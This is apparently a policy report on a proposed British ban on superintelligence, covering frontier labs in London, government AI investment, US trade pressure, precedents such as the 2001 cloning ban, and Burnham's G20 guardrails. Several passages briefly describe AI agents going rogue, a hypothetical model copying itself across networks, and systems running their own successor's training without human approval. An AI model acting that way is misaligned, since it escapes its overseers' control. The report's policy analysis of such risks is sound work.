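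There is no public figure for London's share of Google's frontier work. The evidence suggests that the share is large but London has lost influence. In March 2026 Hassabis said that the teams moving into Google's new £1 billion London headquarters would be "pioneering the path towards artificial general intelligence" (LBC's *Google to start long-awaited move into Platform 37 London HQ this summer*). Some London employees have threatened to stop working on Gemini in protest at Google's military contracts, a threat that would have little force if their contribution were small.

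The people who direct Gemini, however, are now mostly in California. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reported in August that Google wanted its AI leaders in one place because working across two continents had complicated decisions. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had already moved to California, took over Google DeepMind's daily operations that month. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He remains in London, which Google still describes as an important hub.

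Sobel's bill would therefore cover many of Gemini's researchers, even if they trained models on American servers, but few of the people in charge of Gemini.

### Other laboratories in London

OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in February 2026, when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told City AM that London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research. They had already worked on GPT-5.2 and on Codex, an AI agent that writes software. ITPro reported in *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push* that by April OpenAI employed about 200 people in London, including sales and support staff, and had found an office for more than 500 people, which should open in 2027.

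These jobs are very well paid. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) calculates from the accounts of OpenAI's British company that it spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff that year, or about £2.3 million each. At the top income tax rate of 45%, that would bring the Treasury roughly £100 million a year, though the true amount could be quite different because much of the pay is in shares.

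Anthropic also has an office in King's Cross, near Google's. In *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, Constantin (2026) wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to expand in the city while British start-ups struggled to compete. It is less clear how much of its frontier research Anthropic does there. The National's *Google leads spree of prime office purchases in London* (2026) reports a September forecast by the property company CBRE that AI firms could occupy 4 million square feet of London offices by 2033, up from 1.5 million earlier this year. CBRE profits from a busy office market, and its forecast covers every kind of AI firm, including Wayve, which makes software for self-driving cars.

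Researchers may also leave Google DeepMind to start new laboratories. David Silver, one of its best-known researchers, left the London office this year to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. A ban would apply to any prohibited work such a company did in Britain.

Only one frontier laboratory has its headquarters in Britain, but other companies increasingly do frontier research there. A ban would therefore affect researchers at several companies, and its cost will grow if OpenAI and Anthropic expand there as planned.

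### Less to lose and less to gain

The UK has few frontier developers, so it should still find a ban easier to pass than the United States would. No large British-owned company depends on building superintelligence, so fewer voters, investors and local MPs have a direct reason to defend it. Some Google DeepMind staff also disagree with their employer. In a vote among employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union, 98% backed the request for union recognition. They want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work they object to on moral grounds. But their complaint is about military uses of AI, so campaigners can't assume they would support a ban on superintelligence.

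A British ban would do little to slow the development of superintelligence, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could continue the prohibited work in California. They would lose some excellent researchers in London for a while, though many would probably accept an offer to move. Most of the ban's benefit would have to come from other countries copying it.

Google DeepMind also matters more to ministers because Britain has no other laboratory like it. The United States could lose a frontier laboratory and still lead the field, but Britain would have much less claim to be an AI power without Google DeepMind. One of the company's vice-presidents, Raia Hadsell, is an AI ambassador for the government, and Burnham consulted Hassabis two days before warning MPs about AI.

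### What the government has promised

The policy began with the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, in which the technology investor Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations. The government set out to increase publicly owned compute twentyfold by 2030 and create AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity.

In November 2025 ministers announced an AI Growth Zone in South Wales, with £10 billion of investment and more than 5,000 jobs over a decade. The government is contributing £5 million to each zone, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. The department also promised almost £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, and said businesses had committed £24.25 billion to the UK in one month.

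Ministers also signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, covering matters such as the use of AI in public services. In September that year Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American companies announced large investments in Britain around the same time.

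In March 2026 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, promised £2.5 billion for AI and quantum computing and said the UK would "achieve the fastest AI adoption in the G7" (HM Treasury's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* (2026)). Her successor, John Healey, delivered his Budget on 28 October. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade body techUK, puts the Budget's AI package at more than £700 million. About £415 million of that is for security, including £120 million for AISI, and £140 million is for sovereign AI.

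Healey also announced a Data Centre Covenant. Operators that create jobs, invest in local communities and protect water supplies would get priority for grid connections, according to CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*. A lawyer quoted in ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* doubted it would make much difference to large developers, since most already work similarly.

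### Announced investment and money spent

Several of the largest figures are plans by private companies, which can change them.

| Announcement | Size | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Google's UK investment | £5 billion | Includes a £790 million data centre at Waltham Cross |
| Microsoft's UK investment | $30 billion, half of it capital spending | Microsoft left the project for the UK's largest AI data centre but says its overall plan stands |
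| Stargate UK, from OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale | 8,000 AI chips at first, later more than 30,000 | OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 |
| Budget package for AI | More than £700 million | Healey allocated the money on 28 October, so departments can have spent little of it |

Google has made the most visible progress on its promises. In November it announced that, in addition to its £5 billion plan, it would buy 6 Pancras Square, an office it had rented for ten years, according to ITPro's *Google snaps up former UK HQ amid AI-driven spike in rents*. The reported price was about £500 million. LBC's *Microsoft to join tech rivals with office move to London's 'knowledge quarter'* reports that Microsoft will move its main London office to King's Cross in 2028.

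Some of the government's spending announcements overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The £2.5 billion announced in March included £500 million for British AI companies, which looks like the money already promised to the Sovereign AI Unit. techUK notes that the Budget repackaged existing funds for quantum computing.

Ministers are probably more cautious about a ban because companies have not yet spent all the money they have promised. A company that has already built a data centre will usually keep using it, but one that has only announced a project can cancel it cheaply and blame the government.

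### Would the laboratories leave?

Google moved its AI leadership to California, which shows how easily senior researchers can relocate, but it did so for commercial reasons and with no ban in place. Stargate UK is better evidence that regulation matters. OpenAI said it had paused the project because of concerns about regulation and energy costs. It did not cite a superintelligence ban, and the pause came five months before Sobel introduced his bill. A week after the pause, ITPro reported on OpenAI's new London office, so those concerns evidently did not stop it from hiring researchers.

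No leading laboratory appears to have publicly threatened to leave Britain if Parliament passes a ban. Google announced its office purchase after the bill was introduced and a parliamentary committee had recommended a similar ban. That could mean Google would stay despite a ban, but it more likely means Google doesn't expect one.

A company could also move only the work that the law restricted. Suppose 40 people in London use Gemini to design and run experiments on its successor, without approving each important stage. Google could transfer that team to California and leave thousands of other employees where they are. Britain would lose only 40 highly paid jobs, but the research would continue. Ministers who fear a mass departure and campaigners who expect a ban to stop dangerous work may therefore both be overestimating the effect of a ban.

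### Dependence on American models

Britain already relies on American AI companies for some of its security. In October a flaw in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, temporarily took 32 government services offline. OpenAI's technology had found the flaw, and British cyber security officials worked with the company to contain it, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. A new government laboratory for protection against biological threats will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

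British companies also worry about this dependence. UKAI, a trade body for AI firms, warned that the country risked "becoming a vassal state", according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). UKAI's members would benefit from the public investment it wants, but it describes the problem much as the government does. In September, Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reported a related argument that emergency powers over AI would not be enough unless British businesses also relied less on foreign technology.

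This gives ministers a reason not to antagonise the companies, but there is no public evidence that any company has threatened to withdraw its models over a ban. The bill would not stop a hospital or a cyber security team from using existing American models, or later ones that were not ASI systems. If the companies retaliated by withdrawing their models, they would lose British customers. Avoiding a ban would not guarantee access, as AISI found in September.

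The concern is stronger for future systems. If an American company produced a model that was extremely good at both attacking and defending networks, a British ban might prevent banks and hospitals from using it while criminals abroad used it anyway. Sobel's reply that nobody could control superintelligent weapons would also apply to superintelligent defences.

### Trade pressure from Washington

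At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, the leader of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that President Trump's administration firmly opposed global AI governance, according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). The administration has also used technology as leverage over Britain, pausing the Tech Prosperity Deal in December 2025 because of wider trade disagreements, reportedly including food standards and Britain's tax on large digital companies.

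That pause is the best evidence that trade pressure could affect British AI law, although reports did not list AI safety among the disputes. The US government does not appear to have threatened the UK over Sobel's bill. It could easily object if ministers adopted a ban, because nearly all the leading laboratories affected would be American-owned, as are most of the companies affected by the digital tax.

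Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book about Google DeepMind, supports urgent regulation but thinks Europe will have to follow the United States, according to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). If he is right, a British ban would be much more likely after an American one than before it. But whether to follow is a political choice, and Britain kept its digital tax for years despite American objections.

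### The belief that safety means building AI in Britain

Ministers have stated this reason openly, so it needs less guesswork than the others. Narayan thinks building AI in Britain is the only lasting way to reduce the risks. In October he criticised people on the left who say "let's not build it" and leave the technology to foreign countries, and people on the right who would let "tech barons" do as they like. Reeves had made a similar argument in March, warning against leaving AI to countries with different values. Narayan added in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the country could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

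Narayan's argument is reasonable for AI in general, since a country that builds its own systems has more experts to call on and is less exposed if a foreign supplier cuts it off. But it doesn't show that anyone should build superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control such a system, building it in London and instructing it to follow British values would not make it safe. The argument holds only if developers can solve the control problem, or if building less powerful systems in Britain is enough.

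The government is also spending far too little to create a British rival at the frontier. The Budget's £140 million for sovereign AI is less than a thousandth of the $205 billion that Google may spend on capital investment in 2026. techUK calls the Budget sum modest by global standards, and the £60 million of it set aside for the Sovereign AI Fund will go towards physical and industrial AI. Frontier AI built in Britain will mostly come from Google DeepMind and the London offices of American companies. The policy therefore makes ministers more anxious to keep those companies, although its stated purpose is to make Britain less dependent on them.

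Tom Ough's version relies less on them. In an article summarised in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, he argued that Britain could gain influence by building many more data centres and concentrating on open-weight models, which anyone can download. More data centres would give the UK something to bargain with and facilities to inspect. But open-weight models fit poorly with a superintelligence ban, because developers cannot reliably recall them.

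### What would remain legal

Much of the growth policy does not need superintelligence. The aim of adopting AI faster than the rest of the G7 mainly concerns existing tools, such as software that summarises hospital patients' notes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, would be legal under a ban. Wayve's driving software and the drug research at Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, would most likely be legal too. Google's claim that its products contribute £140 billion to the UK economy is also about existing products, such as Gemini, Search and YouTube.

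This is a strong reply to the claim that a ban would end Britain's AI industry. It is less reassuring for the frontier laboratories because of the draft's rules on precursors. OpenAI, whose London researchers help develop a coding agent, could keep selling the current version but would face legal risk if a new one was also better at hacking. A narrower bill would reduce that risk, but it might also give dangerous systems more time to develop unnoticed.

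Supporters also argue that safety rules help growth, and the government accepts a version of this. In the Budget, it said that AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury expects spending on security to give investors the confidence to build in Britain. The Budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. An accident that turned the public against AI could cost the industry more than careful testing would.

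But ministers use this argument to justify security spending and standards, which leave companies free to develop more powerful models. The argument supports a ban only if superintelligence is dangerous enough to threaten the rest of the industry. Investors would also want to know exactly what was illegal, and the May draft leaves much of that unclear.

### What Hassabis and Google have said

Hassabis supports regulation and would accept a slowdown in some circumstances. In February 2026 he called for "smart regulation" of serious risks, including misuse and loss of human control. When the BBC asked whether he could slow development to give researchers more time, he said his company could contribute but was only one of many in the field, Malay Mail reported. That description is fair, and it explains why he might object to a ban that bound his London staff but not their rivals in California.

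Hassabis published a more detailed plan in July. He wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, participation would be voluntary at first and compulsory later, other countries would then agree on the most important rules, and models below the frontier would be exempt. Developers would share new models with the body 30 days before launch. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown between the frontier laboratories if it found major risks.

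If the body discovered that a new Gemini model could copy itself across computer networks, it might ask Google and its competitors to slow down until they had better safeguards. Under the ASI Security Bill, a British developer would have to stop prohibited work even if its competitors continued, and finding better safeguards would not end the ban. Hassabis's plan could delay superintelligence, but he proposed it as a way to reach advanced AI safely, and he expects that technology to begin "a new age for humanity".

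His later comments were more general. In October he said governments had to balance regulation with opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). On 1 December he publicly backed Burnham's warning and called AI regulation and governance very important, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). Burnham had asked for an international agreement, so Hassabis was not endorsing a British ban.

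Neither Hassabis nor Google appears to have taken a public position on Sobel's bill. Google's recent statements about Britain have been mostly about investment. In *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* (Alessi, 2026), the head of Google's British business presented the office purchase as part of a long-term commitment to the country. Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day, so even his support for a ban would not commit the company. His support would still make it harder for ministers to argue that a ban would drive the laboratory out of Britain.

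## Earlier British bans and pioneering laws

In 2001, as a health minister, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath introduced the bill that outlawed human reproductive cloning and took it through the Lords. In January 2026, the Labour peer asked ministers to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Two other useful comparisons are the Climate Change Act 2008, which grew out of a campaign group's draft, and the Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010, which put an international treaty into British law. All three were government bills, unlike Sobel's.

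### The cloning ban of 2001

Under an Act of 1990, a regulator licenses the use of human embryos in fertility treatment and research. The Act described these as embryos "where fertilisation is complete". In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, which they had cloned by replacing the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult cell. This method involves no fertilisation, so a human embryo cloned this way might fall outside the Act. Government lawyers thought a court would look at the Act's purpose and rule that it covered such embryos.

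The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, challenged that view in the High Court and won. On 15 November 2001 the judge ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, so anyone could create one in Britain without a licence. Hunt opened the Lords debate on the government's bill 11 days later, according to Hansard (2001). Peers passed it that day and MPs passed it in a single day on 29 November, as SPUC's *News 30 November 2001* (2001) reported. The bill received Royal Assent on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling.

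Ministers said they were hurrying because people from overseas had said they would come to Britain to clone a human being, and because an American company had just announced that it had cloned human embryos. But the government had already promised a ban in August 2000 and again in Labour's 2001 manifesto, so the court ruling affected only the timing of the ban. By contrast, the government in office during the AI incidents of summer 2026 had never promised to ban superintelligence.

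The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, which had only two sections, made it an offence to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The maximum penalty was 10 years in prison, a fine or both.

The drafters avoided the word "cloning" because people used it to mean different things. They also didn't list the forbidden techniques, since the minister Hazel Blears expected any list to be out of date within months. According to Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*, she told MPs that the only test the law needed was how the embryo had been created. Nobody could implant an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation.

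Several MPs supported the aim but disliked the rush. The bill did not stop anyone from implanting a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, or from sending one abroad. The Labour MP Lynne Jones thought it more urgent to regulate the creation of cloned embryos, which the ruling had left uncontrolled. Ministers kept the ban narrow because they wanted to let scientists study cloned embryos under licence.

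The House of Lords later closed the original gap by rejecting the ProLife Alliance's argument and ruling that the 1990 Act applied to cloned embryos (BioNews, *Never mind the law on cloning*). Parliament repealed the 2001 ban in 2009 and replaced it with a stricter rule. Clinics may now implant only "permitted" embryos, which must come from fertilisation and have unaltered DNA, although ministers can make exceptions to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. An emergency ban can therefore be short and imperfect if Parliament is willing to revise it later.

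### How a campaign's draft became the Climate Change Act

*Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, gives a detailed history of the Big Ask campaign. Childs worked on the campaign, so the account is partly an insider's, but it also draws on interviews with politicians and officials.

In late 2004 two campaigners had the idea for a climate law, and one of them wrote a two-page bill. The bill would have made the government cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3% every year, report annually to Parliament and dock ministers' pay if they repeatedly failed. Three backbenchers presented it to the Commons on 7 April 2005: Michael Meacher for Labour, John Gummer for the Conservatives and Norman Baker for the Liberal Democrats. Parliament dissolved for a general election soon afterwards and the bill fell. Friends of the Earth had never expected it to pass, knowing that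 so large a change would need a government bill.

They then asked MPs to sign a motion calling for the law. More than 200 had signed by July 2005 and about 300 by May 2006, but ministers still would not commit themselves. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary when the campaign began, had rejected the idea in a television interview.

On 1 September 2006, when 380 MPs had signed, the Conservative leader David Cameron appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a bill. The Liberal Democrats supported it the same day. Within six weeks Beckett's successor, David Miliband, promised legislation. He had said privately that Labour could not be seen as "the only party not supporting this idea". The government announced its bill in the Queen's Speech of 15 November 2006, about 19 months after the backbenchers had presented theirs. By then 412 of the 646 MPs had signed, including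 a majority in every party. The signatures made it easier for ministers to promise a bill, but competition between the parties seems to have determined the timing.

The government kept legally binding cuts but replaced the annual targets with five-year "carbon budgets" and an indicative range for each year, because a single cold winter could push emissions above an annual limit. It also left out the pay penalty and added an independent advisory committee, which Cameron had proposed in his own draft. Ministers at first wanted a 60% cut by 2050, but raised this to 80% after more than 80 Labour MPs demanded it and the new committee recommended it.

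MPs approved the final version by 463 votes to three on 28 October 2008, and it became law the next month. The process took just over three and a half years. If Sobel's bill followed the same timetable, ministers would announce their own version in April 2028 and Parliament would pass it in April 2030, after the latest possible date for the next general election.

### The treaty behind the cluster munitions ban

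Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter small explosives over a wide area. Some of these explosives don't go off at first but kill civilians later. Britain used cluster munitions in the Falklands in 1982, in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, in Yugoslavia in 1999 and in Iraq again in 2003 (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2010). UK Parliament (2010) called Britain a "relatively late convert" to a total ban, but it was among the 94 states that signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Oslo on 3 December 2008.

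A treaty does not change British law by itself. Article 1 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions bans member states from using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring these weapons. Parliament had to turn those duties into offences that courts could apply to people. TSO's catalogue entry for the official notes, *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010*, describes this as the Act's main purpose.

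Ministers introduced the Cluster Munitions Bill in the Lords on 19 November 2009. The Commons agreed to its second reading without a vote in March 2010, according to UK Parliament's *Cluster Munitions Bill passes second reading in Commons* (2010). The bill received Royal Assent on 25 March, four months after its introduction. The government could then formally bind the UK to the convention by ratifying it, knowing that British courts could enforce it. It ratified on 4 May, and the convention took effect for the UK on 1 November. By December 2013 the UK had destroyed its stockpile of 190,828 cluster munitions, according to The Monitor's *United Kingdom*.

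### Five points of comparison

| | Cloning, 2001 | Climate change, 2008 | Cluster munitions, 2010 | Superintelligence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the target | One test, based on how an embryo began | A measurable cut in emissions | A physical weapon that a treaty defines | An ability to overcome the state, plus precursors |
| Cost to British industry | Very low | Large but spread across the economy | Low, as the armed forces bore most of it | Concentrated on frontier laboratories and some start-ups |
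| Government support | Yes | No at first, then yes | Yes, after a late change of mind | No |
| Party consensus | No party defended cloning | All three main parties supported a law | All three main parties supported the ban | A minority drawn from several parties |
| Other countries first | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Superintelligence is by far the hardest of the four to define. The cloning test worked because it concerned a method, and a clinic's records would show which method the clinic had used. Laboratories can use the same methods to train a harmless model and a dangerous one, so the ASI Security Bill has to rely on what a system can do. The bill's closest equivalent to the cloning test is its ban on automated AI research, which depends on whether a person approved each important stage.

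The 2001 cloning ban also applied only to implantation. A cloned embryo in a dish could not become a baby without that step, so Parliament could forbid it and still permit research. For superintelligence, a ban that applied only to release might take effect too late, so the ASI Security Bill also covers precursors and cannot be as short as the 2001 Act.

The cloning ban had an unusual economic advantage because it could help the neighbouring bioscience industry. Liam Fox, speaking for the Conservatives, said that public confidence in British bioscience was one of his party's reasons for not opposing the bill. The Climate Change Act affected far more businesses, but some energy companies joined environmental groups in July 2005 to ask for annual targets because they wanted certainty before they invested. No frontier laboratory has asked for a superintelligence ban in the same way. The closest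 is a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at Davos in January 2026. According to Hansard (2026), Hunt told peers that Hassabis would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

The climate campaign offers supporters of a ban the most encouragement on government policy, since ministers dismissed the idea of a climate law in 2005 and adopted it in 2006. But the government already had emissions targets, and the new law made them binding. Ministers now accept that advanced AI is dangerous but have no policy of stopping its development. There is also no equivalent of Cameron. The Conservative front bench worries that hostile states would ignore an agreement, so Burnham does not risk being the only party leader against a ban.

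Near-unanimous votes can overstate how much MPs agree. When the Climate Change Bill passed its second reading by 344 votes to three, the Labour MP Colin Challen complained in a motion that far fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted for it (UK Parliament (2008)). MPs did agree in principle on cloning, and one Labour MP doubted that anyone in the chamber would say they favoured it. By contrast, some politicians want advanced AI research to continue. In the January debate, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence.

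Britain was not the first country to ban human cloning or cluster munitions. Germany had outlawed human cloning in 1990, and 30 states had ratified the cluster munitions convention by the time Parliament considered its bill. Only the climate law was a world first, as Friends of the Earth Europe's *World's first climate law is a victory for people power* (2008) announced. That law is not a prohibition. It legally binds the government to meet carbon budgets, but nobody goes to prison if the government misses one.

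The climate law influenced other countries, but slowly. Friends of the Earth and the Foreign Office promoted it at seminars in nine European capitals in 2009 and 2010. Austria passed a climate law in 2011, Denmark in 2014, Finland and Ireland in 2015 and Sweden in 2017. Carter and Childs do not claim that the campaign caused these laws. Hungary's government withdrew its own climate bill under pressure from the fossil fuel lobby. Lord Clement-Jones told peers in January that many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years, so a British ban that spread at this pace might reach other countries too late.

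### Banning something that others can still do

MPs and peers debated in 2001 whether a ban in one country was worthwhile. Baroness Knight of Collingtree, a Conservative, quoted President Chirac's view that "nothing will be resolved by banning certain practices in one country" if scientists could work elsewhere. Fox replied in the Commons that people who argued this "confuse globalisation with powerlessness", and that Britain could at least set ethical limits for itself.

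Fox's answer was a good one for cloning, because a cloned child born abroad would not endanger anyone in Britain. It is weaker for superintelligence, which could threaten Britain wherever somebody built it.

The cluster munitions ban is a better precedent for acting without the United States. The American defence department regarded the weapons as a military necessity, and the Obama administration opposed the convention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2011). Parliament banned them anyway, but the Act lets ministers authorise visiting forces from countries outside the convention to keep cluster munitions on British territory or move them through it. Article 36's *Briefing for UK Parliamentarians on cluster munitions* reproduces an official answer saying that the Americans knew of this provision and needed it to remove their own stocks.

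A similar exception for American AI companies would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence ban, because they own nearly all the frontier laboratories in Britain. Ministers would have to impose the ban on these companies, which Parliament did not have to do in 2010.

### How politicians have applied precedents to AI

When Hunt called for a moratorium on 29 January 2026, he cited a 1980s recommendation on embryo research rather than his own cloning bill, and credited the example to the Conservative peer Baroness Harding. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had recommended that scientists should not experiment on human embryos for longer than 14 days after fertilisation. At the time, scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Hunt said that settling the moral question early had reassured the public and become "a national competitive advantage" for British research.

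The 14-day rule is good evidence that Parliament can set a limit before anyone can reach it. But Hunt also said, wrongly, that Warnock's work on in vitro fertilisation came long before science made the practice possible. As he had told the Lords in 2001, the committee began in 1982, four years after the first test-tube baby was born. Parliament did not legislate until 1990, when it created a licensing system with a few absolute limits. That system is closer to the regulator that the business committee wants for frontier AI than to a general ban. Nobody has a measure of superintelligence that inspectors could check as easily as they can count 14 days.

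Other speakers preferred international precedents. Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of countries have ratified. Clement-Jones chose the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Only 24 countries signed it when it opened in September 1987, and it was not universally ratified until 2009, although he claimed that every country signed within two years. The protocol still supports his general point, since countries agreed on it during the Cold War. But it regulated chemicals that manufacturers could replace, and a company that wants superintelligence is unlikely to accept a less capable system as a substitute.

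The Conservative peer Lord Markham drew the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. He said they need uranium enrichment and huge facilities that other countries can observe, yet North Korea still acquired the weapons. He thought superintelligence would be easier to build and hide, so a "one-sided moratorium" would constrain the West. His comparison understates how hard it is to build frontier AI, which currently needs a great deal of compute and electricity. It is more persuasive for systems that already exist, because a model's weights, unlike a uranium plant, can be copied and stolen.

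Two crossbench peers also opposed a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable and wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence instead. Lord Patel, who feared losing medical advances, wanted Britain to cooperate with countries that had begun regulating. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium highly desirable but did not expect one while Donald Trump was president. Replying for the government, Baroness Lloyd of Effra argued that leading in developing and using AI would keep Britain "safest of all", and did not discuss the precedents.

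The climate campaign has had less attention in these debates, but lgonza applies it directly to ControlAI and calls it the strongest comparison for a request that no country had yet granted. The comparison is limited, as lgonza acknowledges, because by 2005 most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and Friends of the Earth only had to persuade them of a new remedy. ControlAI started without agreement on either the danger or the remedy.

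In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former Labour defence secretary Des Browne argues that the UK should prohibit superintelligence on its own soil first and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. This would reverse the order Britain followed on cluster munitions, where it first agreed to the text of an international convention, in May 2008, while Browne was defence secretary. ControlAI's draft bill follows the order he recommends.

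Legislating first would let Britain offer other governments a working definition, much as it offered them carbon budgets. But Britain would have to enforce the ban alone during the negotiations, and might have to rewrite the offence if the eventual treaty defined superintelligence differently. Parliament could reduce the disadvantages of waiting by passing the ban now and bringing it into force only when an agreed group of countries had done the same. British laboratories could continue working on superintelligence until then.

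## The proposed G20 agreement on AI safety

Browne and ControlAI want Britain to ban superintelligence first and seek a treaty afterwards. The government wants international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that countries should agree common principles on AI before Britain introduced a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes G20 leaders will adopt those principles as a "Manchester Compact" at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

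### Burnham's evidence on 30 November

Burnham told MPs that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm" but could also be "a major force for good", LBC reported. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, which he said "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. He relied on AISI's letter.

He also said that attackers had apparently used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are a good reason to improve cyber defences, but they involve people misusing existing AI and add little to the case for banning superintelligence.

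Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Cabinet committees settle policy that affects several departments, so this one could decide whether the government introduces an AI bill. 10 Downing Street describes the committee's job as "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", which means the same ministers will weigh growth against safety. Burnham said he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

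When MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill let ministers add requirements, but accepted that it did not fully address the wider problems of AI. The government has no timetable for a dedicated bill. Ten days before Burnham's answer, it responded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants a comprehensive AI law, by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators.

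Burnham himself gave the best argument against waiting for the summit. According to UA.News, he told MPs that it would be too late to respond in November 2027 and that governments might have to start introducing safeguards sooner. Ministers could introduce some safeguards through AISI or the cyber bill, but neither would outlaw superintelligence. If a dedicated bill had to wait for the compact, ministers could not introduce it until December 2027, about 19 months before this Parliament must dissolve.

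### The four guardrails compared with a ban

Burnham proposed four "guardrails", or safeguards, for the compact.

| Guardrail | What developers would have to do | How a superintelligence ban differs |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Make AI do what people want, notice when it goes wrong and be able to step in | Developers may not build the system, even if they expect to control it |
| Openness | Tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Reporting a prohibited project does not make it legal |
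| Independent checks | Let outside experts check how they manage risks | No expert can approve a prohibited system |
| Public benefit | Build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it from "bad actors" | A good purpose is no defence |

As announced, the compact does not prohibit any class of system. A company could try to build superintelligence and comply with all four guardrails if it kept the system under control, disclosed the risks and allowed outside checks.

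The first guardrail comes closest to a ban. Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, WSOC-TV reported. Read literally, this would prohibit a laboratory from letting an AI system design and train its successor without a person's approval, which ControlAI's draft bill also forbids. A strict version could also require developers to prove that they could control a system before they trained it. AISI knows of no method that could fully ensure such control, so this version would act as a ban until someone found one. A looser version might require only monitoring and an off switch, so a company could install these and continue development.

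If a laboratory in California wanted its best model to run its entire next training project, under the compact it might tell the American government, invite outside experts to examine its safeguards and keep staff on duty who could stop the model. But nothing announced so far would oblige the laboratory to stop the project if the experts found the safeguards inadequate. Negotiators could add that obligation, and it would matter far more for superintelligence than the other details they have to settle.

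Some in the industry already accept much of what Burnham proposes. In a November essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for laws on risk assessment, testing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He went further than the four guardrails by also calling for measures to manage the pace of frontier development. His support should make an agreement easier to reach, but it suggests that frontier companies could comply with the compact without giving up their main aim.

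### From Miami to Manchester

Burnham announced the plan at the United Nations in September, when he promised to seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*, a Lithuanian report. Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary until the summer, told Politico that the government had already discussed putting AI at the centre of its G20 presidency before Burnham took office. But his team was still working on the four guardrails the weekend before he gave evidence, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's analysis.

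AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, when Britain takes over the presidency from the United States. British officials plan to bring up the guardrails privately at the summit. They do not expect a separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate the meeting.

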